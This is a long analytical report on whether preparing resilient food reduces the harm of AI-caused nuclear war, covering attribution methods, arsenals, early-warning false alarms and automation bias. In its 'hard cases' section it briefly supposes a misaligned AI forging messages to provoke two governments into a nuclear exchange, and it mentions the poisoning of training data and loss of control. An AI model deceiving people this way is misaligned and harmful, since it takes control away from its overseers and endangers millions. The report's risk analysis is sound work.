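# Resilient food as protection against nuclear war caused by AI

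## The proposed chain from AI to nuclear war to famine

Resilient food is food whose production can continue, or grow quickly, after a catastrophe that ruins ordinary harvests. Researchers first proposed it as a response to disasters that dim the sun, such as nuclear war. The argument for its relevance to artificial intelligence has three premises. Part of the danger from AI is that it could cause a nuclear war. Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war could come from famine, rather than from blast, fire or radiation. Resilient food could prevent many of those deaths. If all three premises are right, preparing resilient food reduces the harm AI might do, without changing AI itself.

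### Five links

The argument is easier to test as a chain:

1. **AI raises the chance of nuclear war.** Some wars happen that would not have happened, or not then, without an effect of AI.
2. **The war burns enough cities.** Warheads that fall on missile silos in empty country produce far less smoke than warheads that fall on cities.
3. **Soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail.** The smoke has to rise high enough to stay up for years, and there has to be enough of it.
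4. **People can produce food anyway.** Some combination of crops, sea life and factories has to work in a cold, dim world.
5. **The food reaches people and changes humanity's prospects.** Survivors have to be able to get it, and having it has to make a difference to whether civilisation recovers.

The links multiply. Let *a* be the amount by which AI raises the chance of nuclear war, *c* the chance that such a war burns enough cities, and *s* the chance that the soot then ruins harvests across the world. Let *f* be the share of the resulting hunger that prepared food production could meet, and *d* the share of that food that gets to hungry people. If *N* people would otherwise starve, the expected number of lives that preparation saves is

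*a × c × s × f × d × N*

As an invented example, suppose AI adds one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war, each of the next four factors is one half, and two billion people would starve. The product is 1.25 million lives. If only one such war in fifty burns enough cities, with the other numbers unchanged, the product drops to 50,000. No improvement in food technology can make up for that, because even perfect production and delivery would only multiply the result by four. A sceptic can therefore undermine the case by showing that any one of the five factors is very small. But *N* is so large that a chain of fairly unlikely steps can still lead to a large expected loss.

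Each factor is also conditional on the ones before it. A bigger war burns more cities and makes severe soot more likely, but it also wrecks more of the ports, power stations and factories that food production would need afterwards. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, warn that a full-scale nuclear war could take away both sunlight and infrastructure. Estimating the food links for a world with working industry and then multiplying them by the chance of the worst war gives too high an answer.

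The formula counts lives but leaves out the second half of the last link, the effect on humanity's prospects. That half concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Food could save a great many people but make little difference to the risk of such a catastrophe if humanity would have recovered from the famine anyway.

If the link between AI and nuclear war is weak, AI is a poor reason to prepare resilient food, but there are other reasons. A nuclear war in which AI played no part can also block sunlight, as can a large volcanic eruption. Florian Ulrich Jehn, a food security researcher at the FernUniversität in Hagen, argues for preparation on these broader grounds. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn writes that volcanologists put the chance of an eruption the size of Tambora's in 1815 at roughly one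 in six this century.

### Deterrence, warning and retaliation

Nuclear-armed states try to deter nuclear attacks by threatening to retaliate. For the threat to work, some of their weapons have to survive a first strike. Strategists call these weapons second-strike forces. Submarines carry many of them because a submarine on patrol is very hard to find. Missiles on trucks can also move and hide, but silos are fixed, and an enemy can learn their positions in peacetime.

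A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and leaders who fear losing the missiles in their silos may want to launch them before the incoming warheads land. This practice, called launch on warning, relies heavily on early warning (the satellites, radars and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders). A convincing false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Russia and the United States guard against this by requiring two independent methods to detect an attack before leaders authorise retaliation. China appears to be building a similar system, according to *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The chapter cites a US Department of Defense assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch. An alert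 goes to a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably corroborate it. China has nonetheless kept its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

AI could disturb this arrangement in several ways. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, describes some of them in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Faster warfare leaves leaders less time to think. Under stress they may also show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Autonomous weapons might hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply. In all these cases, the person with the authority to launch can remain fully in charge and still act on bad information, which is why Kimball calls keeping a "human in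 the loop" necessary but insufficient.

Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems. Analysts' working assumption is that it mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and is largely absent from launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. But all nine nuclear states keep these systems secret, so it is hard to know how far AI is used in them, and the assumption is weak evidence either way.

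Kimball cites a real attack on nuclear-related infrastructure, India's strikes during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) confirms that India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI adds that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, and it does not mention AI in connection with the strikes. The episode shows that nuclear-armed states will take this kind of risk, but it does not support the idea that retaliation follows automatically.

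### Arsenals after New START

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, available for use. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

The table divides up the usable stockpile. Most of the figures come from SIPRI's own publications, but the American and Pakistani ones come from press reports of SIPRI's data in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, and The Wire, an Indian news site. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

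| State | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| Pakistan | about 170 |
| North Korea | about 60 |
| France, Britain, India and Israel together | about 800 |

The total number of nuclear warheads worldwide is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. China is adding warheads faster than any other country.

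New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped the two largest nuclear arsenals until it expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each side monitor the other's forces through inspections and data exchanges. The monitoring failed first. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused to take part.

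For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the strategic weapons of the United States or Russia. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates how fast their deployed arsenals could grow. The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and doubling the 400 on its land-based missiles would take longer still. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. FAS thinks a maximum build-up is highly unlikely, but that both countries may add warheads to some systems immediately and to others gradually over the next few years. It also warns that planners on each side will rely more on worst-case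 assumptions because they have less information about the other.

Diplomacy has produced little to replace the treaty. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not agree to any limits on weapons. An analyst pointed out to Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that China had not committed to three-way nuclear negotiations. Some older safeguards survive. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), notes that Washington and Moscow still notify each other of certain missile launches and run crisis communication centres around the clock. China has barely any such agreements with the United States.

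*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that states might find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. The project is just starting, and so far little supports this hope beyond modest progress outside formal arms control.

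Most of this deterioration, including the war in Ukraine, China's build-up and the quarrel over who should join the next treaty, has nothing to do with AI. These problems raise the background risk of nuclear war, which makes it harder to say how much of the total risk comes from AI.

### Sunlight loss and resilient food

The effect of a nuclear war on the climate depends on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain falls to wash it out. Researchers measure this smoke in teragrams (Tg) of soot, each equal to a million tonnes. The same number of warheads could produce very different amounts depending on what they hit and how well it burns, so the severity of a famine can't be predicted from the number of warheads alone. García Martínez and colleagues treat 150 Tg as an extreme case, and cite climate and crop modelling in which the harvest of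 the main staple crops falls by up to about 90% in the worst year.

Nuclear winter is the years of cold, darkness and drought that such soot would cause. This report uses "sunlight loss" for any sudden fall in sunlight that lasts for years, whether from a nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or the impact of an asteroid or comet. The technical literature calls this an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. The wider term is useful because crops with too little light and warmth will fail regardless of what blocked the sunlight.

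The world's food stocks would last its population about six months. That sets the deadline for everything else, and it shapes the definition of resilient food that García Martínez and colleagues use. A method of production qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- it can reliably feed a significant part of the world's population;
- it can keep production high while resources are scarce;
- it can expand fast enough to deliver before stored food runs out.

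The third condition is the hardest to meet, and most of the case for preparing in advance depends on it. The candidate foods are seaweed, protein from microbes and cold-tolerant crops moved to warmer places. People already produce each of these on some scale, but it is doubtful that production could expand fast enough because, as Jehn says, "You cannot start an industry in the month the harvest fails."

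Some useful responses to a famine don't involve resilient food in this sense. For example, people could eat the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, and García Martínez and colleagues expect high prices to push them to do so even without a plan. The benefit of preparation is only what it adds to what hungry people and their governments would do anyway.

The field began with *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), a book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce about how to keep everyone alive if agriculture failed across the world. Much of the work since then has come from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation in Colorado. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 review, the leading survey of resilient food, are affiliated with ALLFED, including Denkenberger, and the fourth is Pearce. They know the subject better than almost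 anyone, but they have spent years arguing for resilient food, so their more hopeful estimates need checking by people with less at stake.

The review connects food to AI only briefly. It notes that rapid progress in AI may raise the risk of nuclear war, citing other researchers instead of arguing the point. It also mentions the fear that AI could help people commit cybercrime on a large scale or develop new biological weapons. Resilient food would matter little if AI killed people in these other ways, since an engineered disease can kill people who have plenty to eat. Food preparations might still help the survivors of a pandemic or a cyberattack that had shut down industry, but those survivors would be farming in normal sunlight without fuel or fertiliser, and would need different preparations.

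## What it means for AI to cause a nuclear war

The first factor in the chain is how much AI raises the chance of nuclear war. Estimating it requires a rule for which wars to count. The usual rule is a counterfactual test, under which a nuclear war is AI-precipitated if it would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time, in the same world without AI's effects.

A nuclear war does not count as caused by AI just because AI was involved. AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, so almost any future nuclear war will probably involve it somewhere.

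A war that AI only makes larger also doesn't count as caused by AI. Suppose two states go to war over a border, and AI targeting software lets them hit more cities before their command systems collapse. The war would have happened anyway, so AI did not cause it, though AI may have caused most of the deaths. Those deaths are counted in the later factors in the chain (how many cities burn, and how much soot they produce), so adding them to the first factor would count them twice.

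### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a standard measure for this kind of question, the attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as the average risk of a disease in a whole population, minus the risk among people without some exposure, divided by the average risk. For nuclear war it becomes

*attributable fraction = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI*

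Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 1.0% with AI and 0.7% without it. AI then adds 0.3 percentage points, and dividing 0.3 by 1.0 gives an attributable fraction of 30%. The factor *a* in the chain is the 0.3 points, not the 30%. If the two risks were 0.10% and 0.07%, the fraction would still be 30%, but AI would add only a tenth as much risk, or 0.03 points.

The fraction also depends on the length of the period. If those yearly risks of 1.0% and 0.7% hold for fifty years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 39.5% with AI and 29.6% without it, and the fraction drops to 25%. It drops because, in some cases where AI causes a nuclear war, another would have happened within the fifty years anyway. In those cases, AI makes the first war happen sooner but doesn't change whether there is one.

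The 0.7% is the hard number to estimate, because we have no second Earth without AI to compare with ours, the way an epidemiologist compares smokers with non-smokers. Comparing today with the years before modern AI won't work either, because that would attribute to AI any risk added by the war in Ukraine and the end of New START. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, a study of disease in Britain, defines the lower risk as the risk if someone intervened to set the exposure to a baseline level. That definition is right for AI too, but nobody can run the intervention, so the number has to come from judgement.

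Whether a nuclear war would have happened without AI also depends on how AI is removed. In Levine's example, eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality very differently from eliminating it through liposuction, so "deaths due to obesity" has no single value. Similarly, "without AI" could mean that governments keep AI out of nuclear command, that they stop racing to build more powerful systems, or that nobody ever invented AI. A war over who leads in AI could still happen in the first of these worlds but not in the last. The counterfactual test removes all of AI's effects, so it uses the last world, which no actual policy could bring about.

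A loose definition of cause will inflate the share of nuclear wars attributed to AI. Levine points out that counting being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer can give an attributable fraction of 100%, which is uninformative. Blaming AI for every nuclear war in which either side used it would soon give a figure close to 100% too.

### When AI lowers the risk

The fraction would be negative if AI lowered the risk. For example, if the risk were 1.0% a year without AI and 0.8% with it, the formula would give (0.8 − 1.0) ÷ 0.8, or −25%, meaning that removing AI would raise the risk by a quarter.

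AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Interviewees frequently suggested that more sensors, and software to combine their data, could make warnings of attack more reliable. Some thought AI could help rivals find ways out of a crisis that human negotiators had missed. Interviewees also hoped for better verification. For example, cryptography might let a state prove that its warheads are in the declared area without revealing their exact positions.

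An American president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that AI could also leave more of that time for thinking by speeding up analysis, but warns that this benefit disappears if states use the extra speed to respond sooner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that very advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and misperceptions that lead people into wars, and might help states make binding promises to each other.

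A few strategists go further and would automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Lowther and McGiffin's fear that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave too little time for people to respond. They argue that if an enemy might destroy American forces before anyone gave an order, an automatic response could restore deterrence. Very few scholars agree, because an automated system could also retaliate against an attack that never happened.

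These are reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't show how large it would be. Shaw and colleagues stress that their interviews are not a consensus. One interviewee raised the problem that developers would have to train AI for warning systems on artificial data, because no large nuclear attack has ever taken place.

The attributable fraction is a net figure, so it can hide large effects that partly offset each other. Suppose that the risk without AI is 0.7% a year, that some uses of AI add 0.5 percentage points, and that others remove 0.2. The total is 1.0% and the fraction is 30%, as before. But if governments could stop the harmful uses and keep the helpful ones, the risk would halve to 0.5%.

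### Five things that can fail

The routes from AI to nuclear war are easiest to sort by what fails:

| What fails | How a nuclear war could follow |
|---|---|
| Information | AI produces or spreads something false, such as a false alarm, and leaders act on it. |
| Advice | Leaders have the right facts but follow a bad recommendation from AI. |
| Survivability of forces | A state thinks AI can find its hidden weapons, and that it must use them early or lose them. |
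| Balance of power | A state fears that a rival's AI will make the rival dominant, and resorts to sabotage or strikes. |
| Control over AI | An AI system acts against its operators' wishes and draws states into a war. |

Sorting them this way is useful because each failure needs a different repair. A second, independent source can correct false information, but it can't reassure a state that fears falling permanently behind. Solving the problem of control wouldn't remove that fear either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how guarantees built into AI hardware could support international agreements, concedes that rapid shifts in power could keep destabilising the world even if an agreement dealt fully with loss of control.

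AI could cause a nuclear war even if a state is mistaken in believing that AI threatens the survivability of its nuclear forces or has shifted the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A war that began this way would pass the counterfactual test, because AI caused the fear.

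Other writers divide the risks differently. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call nuclear instability an underrepresented risk from AI. Besides preventive war, they worry about attacks that provoke a rival to retaliate with force, intelligence that reveals where nuclear weapons are, and AI speeding up military decisions until there is no time for a hotline call. Rendall and colleagues emphasise automation, uncertainty about the balance of power and fear that it is shifting, and they treat loss of control as a separate danger. Both lists fit the table reasonably well, but their agreement is weak evidence that the table is complete, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on both papers.

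*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from their source to the harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical risk. Nuclear weapons come under the first risk, which is about malicious people using AI to do harm, and the worked example is a biological weapon. War between states comes mainly under geopolitical risk, where the race to build AI raises tensions until almost any event could set off a war.

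Chin's geopolitical pathway covers much the same ground as the balance of power in the table. Chin also includes sudden loss of control, although in the paper's example the AI kills people with biological weapons and drones and doesn't provoke a war. A false alarm doesn't clearly fit any of the six pathways, because it is a malfunction rather than misuse or a by-product of rivalry, and the system's operators may badly want peace. Chin distinguishes between harm from AI that works too well and harm from AI that fails, but describes no path from a failed warning or bad advice to nuclear war. Chin doesn't claim to cover every risk and assigns no probabilities, so the omission is weak evidence about how likely these routes are. However, someone who used the six pathways as a checklist could miss them.

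### Hard cases

**A war over chip factories.** Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used for AI. Suppose China attacks the island, the United States intervenes, and the fighting turns nuclear. The war is AI-precipitated if China attacked because it feared losing the race for AI and would otherwise have waited, even if no AI system malfunctioned or gave anyone bad advice. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI. If China would have attacked that year anyway, the war doesn't count as AI-precipitated, even if the two sides fought over the factories.

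In practice the motives would be mixed, and nobody could rerun history to separate them. Researchers could still estimate AI's share of the risk. If competition over chips raised the yearly chance of such a nuclear war from 0.2% to 0.3%, a third of the 0.3% risk would be attributable to AI. If the war then happened, historians might never know whether AI had caused it.

**A leader who would have launched anyway.** One specialist who spoke to Shaw and colleagues worried that AI could write briefings so polished that a president would assume the staff had already checked them. If such a briefing wrongly reported an attack, but the president had already decided to launch for other reasons, the war would not pass the test for being caused by AI, even though AI misled the president.

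When deciding how much food to prepare because of AI, we should count only the wars that would not have happened without it. That excludes this war, since a correct briefing would not have prevented it. Levine reports a similar distinction by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins between "etiologic" cases, in which an exposure helped to bring about the disease, and "excess" cases, which would not have occurred without it. The attributable fraction captures only the excess cases, and Levine says that it usually greatly underestimates the share of cases in which the exposure played a part. An engineer should still worry about the briefing, because it could start a war under a less determined president.

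Now suppose the briefing only makes the president launch ten minutes sooner. If a radar station would have reported an empty sky during those ten minutes and changed the president's mind, AI caused the war. If nothing would have changed the president's mind, AI only made the war start ten minutes earlier, which is too small a difference to count under a sensible reading of "not then".

**An AI that provokes a war.** A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might forge messages that lead two governments to attack each other. This clearly passes the test, because people would not have ordered the launches without the forgeries. It differs from a case in which an AI deliberately uses nuclear weapons itself, because here people gave the orders. It also need not be a full loss of control, because people might still be able to shut the system down afterwards. The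 war is hard to place in a list of dangers because it is both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe.

### Counting one war twice

Surveys of large-scale risks often ask about AI and nuclear war separately. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated threats from AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens and other causes. Separate questions are useful, but adding up the answers requires knowing whether each forecaster counted a nuclear war caused by AI under AI, nuclear war or both.

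In the invented example again, the risk of nuclear war is 1.0% a year, of which AI contributes 0.3 percentage points. If the risk of all other AI catastrophes together is 0.5% a year, an AI specialist might put the total risk from AI at 0.8%, and a nuclear specialist might put the risk of nuclear war at 1.0%. Both would be right, but adding their estimates gives 1.8%, which counts the 0.3 points twice. The correct total is 1.5% (ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes in one year), whether nuclear wars caused by AI are counted under AI or under nuclear war.

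One solution is to count all these wars under nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes roughly this approach by treating AI as a "risk factor", something that makes an existing danger more likely. Nuclear war then needs no second entry under AI, and the attributable fraction shows how much of the existing entry is due to AI. Classifying each catastrophe by its immediate cause is less reliable. If an AI provokes a nuclear war, disabling either the AI or the warheads beforehand would have prevented the deaths, so either could be called the cause.

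The same problem arises when dividing the risk among the routes by which AI could cause war. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that escalation could come from automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information acting together. In a hypothetical set of ten nuclear wars, three would not have happened without AI. The first required only false information, the second required only a fear that AI had exposed hidden forces, and the third required both. Correcting the information would have prevented two of the ten wars, and so would removing the fear. Each route therefore accounts for 20% of the wars, but adding them gives 40% rather than AI's actual share of 30%, because the third war is counted twice.

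Both 20% figures are correct, but adding them counts some wars twice. Levine explains that attributable fractions for different causes usually sum to more than 100% for the same reason. A heart attack may need both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so removing either would have prevented it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes giving each combination of causes its own share. In the example, false information alone would get 10%, fear alone 10%, the two together 10%, and wars without AI's influence 70%. These shares sum to 100%, but no single share shows how many wars correcting the information would prevent.

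Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses from different disasters can be added even when one makes another more likely, as long as each loss is counted only once and the estimates already account for the interaction. These conditions are easy to overlook. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the benefit of delaying superintelligent AI by a year against the extra year of exposure to other dangers, including nuclear war, which it gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century. It concludes that delay would reduce the total risk if the only other dangers were natural ones and standing human-made ones such as nuclear war and climate change. The case for delay is stronger than that comparison suggests if superintelligent AI would make nuclear war more likely, and weaker if it would make nuclear war less likely.

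Double counting can also exaggerate the benefits of preparation. If a food reserve saves a million people after a nuclear war caused by AI, counting them once as saved from nuclear war and again as saved from AI would give a total of two million.

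## AI in early warning and the risk of false alarms

AI could cause a nuclear war by convincing a leader that missiles are on their way when there are none. The likelihood of this depends on the steps between the sensor and the leader, and on how many of them rely on the same software.

### From sensor to leader

The table traces an American warning of a land-based missile fired from Russia, with approximate times. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote.

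| Minutes after launch | What happens | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket's engines. | Simple forms in use; software to discard false tracks in development |
| 2–5 | Staff at a warning centre count the missiles, estimate where they will land and judge whether the attack is real. | Planned: software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data |
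| 5–10 | Senior officers confer and contact the president. | Proposed: summaries and advice |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles as they rise above the horizon. | Proposed: checks for faulty sensors |
| 10–25 | The president decides, and crews receive and carry out any order. | US policy reserves the decision for the president |
| about 30 | The warheads land. | |

Officers may have to contact the president before radars can confirm what the satellites detected. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could land in 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves almost no time to confirm the warning or think.

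The evidence for the right-hand column is patchy because much of the system is secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the American command system has more than 200 components, and its early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon has also announced plans for technology that would combine data from many sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

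In March 2026, the general in charge of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The general was talking about the analysis of large streams of data, which could include early warning but could also mean many routine tasks.

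### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two independent methods must detect an attack. Satellites detect infrared light from a missile's exhaust, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared detector but doesn't produce a radar echo.

Confirmation matters so much because real attacks are extremely rare. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

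*chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, even though the sensor is right almost every day.

If a second sensor were just as good and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 980 of the 1,000 attacks would trigger both sensors. Both would give a false alarm on the same day on only about 10 of the billion days, so about 99% of joint alarms would be real.

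That result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, so the second sensor repeats 10% of the first one's errors. Joint false alarms then rise from 10 to about 10,000, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 9%.

A better model doesn't necessarily fix this. If it cut each sensor's false alarms to a tenth but the second sensor still repeated 10% of the remaining errors, about half of joint alarms would be real. For 99% to be real again, the share of repeated errors would have to fall to about 0.1%. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem, because each would produce only a tenth as many false alarms as before.

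If a crisis raised the chance of a real attack on a given day to one in 1,000, about 91% of a single sensor's alarms would be real. A leader would then have good reason to believe a single alarm that deserved very little trust before the crisis. This would make each false alarm much more dangerous, even though false alarms would be no more frequent.

### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. Its signals had bounced off the rising moon, and the computer misread the echoes as missiles. Officers at the North American air defence command, NORAD, doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

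On 9 November 1979, a computer caused a false alarm by showing data from a simulated Soviet attack, meant for training and testing, on live screens at NORAD and other command centres. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Staff then contacted the satellite and radar sites directly. None had detected an attack, and the alert ended within minutes.

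On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false numbers into warning messages. Screens showed two missiles, then hundreds, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically and differed between command centres, and the sensors had detected nothing.

In the best-known false alarm, a Soviet satellite warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested.

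The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 came from natural phenomena that the warning systems had not been designed to handle. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked, but the computers that carried or displayed their data produced false warnings. A second kind of sensor cannot correct an error that enters after the data have been combined, so staff had to bypass the computers and ask the sensor sites what they had seen. Software that merges all the data into one verdict could introduce errors at this same stage.

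People stopped all four alarms with information that hadn't passed through the faulty part. That is encouraging, but four successes can't show that the checks would work every time, especially during a war.

### A model of war by mistake

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used this history to quantify the risk of inadvertent war, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must all occur for a disaster to happen. A false signal has to arise, officers have to take it seriously at each level of review, the error has to go unresolved, and leaders have to decide to launch.

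The model treats alarms as random events that arrive at some average rate. If *r* is the number of false alarms a year and *q* is the chance that any one of them gets through every check and leads to a launch, then

*chance of inadvertent war in a year = 1 − e^(−rq)*

For small risks this is almost exactly *r × q*. The model separates calm periods from crises because leaders are more likely to believe an alarm in a crisis. In one version, a false alarm can lead to war only during a crisis.

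The resulting estimates run from well below 0.1% to about 7% a year. The range is wide mainly because *q*, the chance that a leader launches nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, has to be estimated by judgement, as no leader has ever done so. Public records give some idea of how often American alarms occurred during the Cold War, but much less about Soviet ones. The range is too wide to establish how dangerous early warning is, let alone how much AI changes that danger.

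The structure is still useful for thinking about AI. Software that halved the number of false alarms would halve *r*. If it also made officers and leaders twice as likely to believe the remaining alarms, *q* would double and the overall risk would not change.

### How a learned system could fail

Most modern AI uses neural networks, which learn from examples. A network for early warning would have plenty of examples of single rockets, because states regularly test missiles and launch satellites, but only artificial data on a large nuclear attack. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises of any kind, and that a system trained on other crises could misread the signals in a nuclear one.

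A network trained on artificial data learns the simulation's assumptions. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that a system might do well in simulated scenarios and still struggle in real operations. If developers trained the satellite software and the radar software on the same simulated attacks, both could make the same mistakes. This is one way the 10% in the example could arise.

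AI warning systems could also misread unfamiliar inputs. The moonrise of 1960 and the sunlight of 1983 caused false alarms in systems with far simpler software. A neural network might handle those two inputs correctly, since engineers now know to include them in training, but it could be just as wrong about the next unfamiliar one. It could be wrong with high confidence, and people might be unable to explain the error within a few minutes.

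An adversary could also interfere with these systems. RSIS points out that someone who corrupted the training data could make a system ignore certain threats, and that the damage might go unnoticed until a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists worries that AI gives attackers more ways into the command system. A state planning an attack would usually want to hide it rather than fake one, because a fake attack invites real retaliation. But a third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a reason to fake an attack. Secrecy makes these systems harder to attack, but it also means that few outsiders can check them.

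### Trust in machines

The danger from these errors depends on whether people catch them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and they knew those instruments were always right.

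These students were not trained warning officers, and nothing serious depended on their choices. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment with a military setting, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short course might move an officer from distrusting AI to trusting it too much.

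Real operations give some support to the worry. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Agahi cites an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets. Both lethal errors happened in conventional war, where officers expect to fire. Nuclear warning officers may be harder to convince that an attack is real, because they expect never to see one.

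Petrov is a counterexample, since he ignored a warning that the system had given with high confidence. But he did so partly because the system was new. An officer whose system had worked well for twenty years would find it much harder to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would be more informative about warning centres than either experiment.

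### How AI could prevent false alarms

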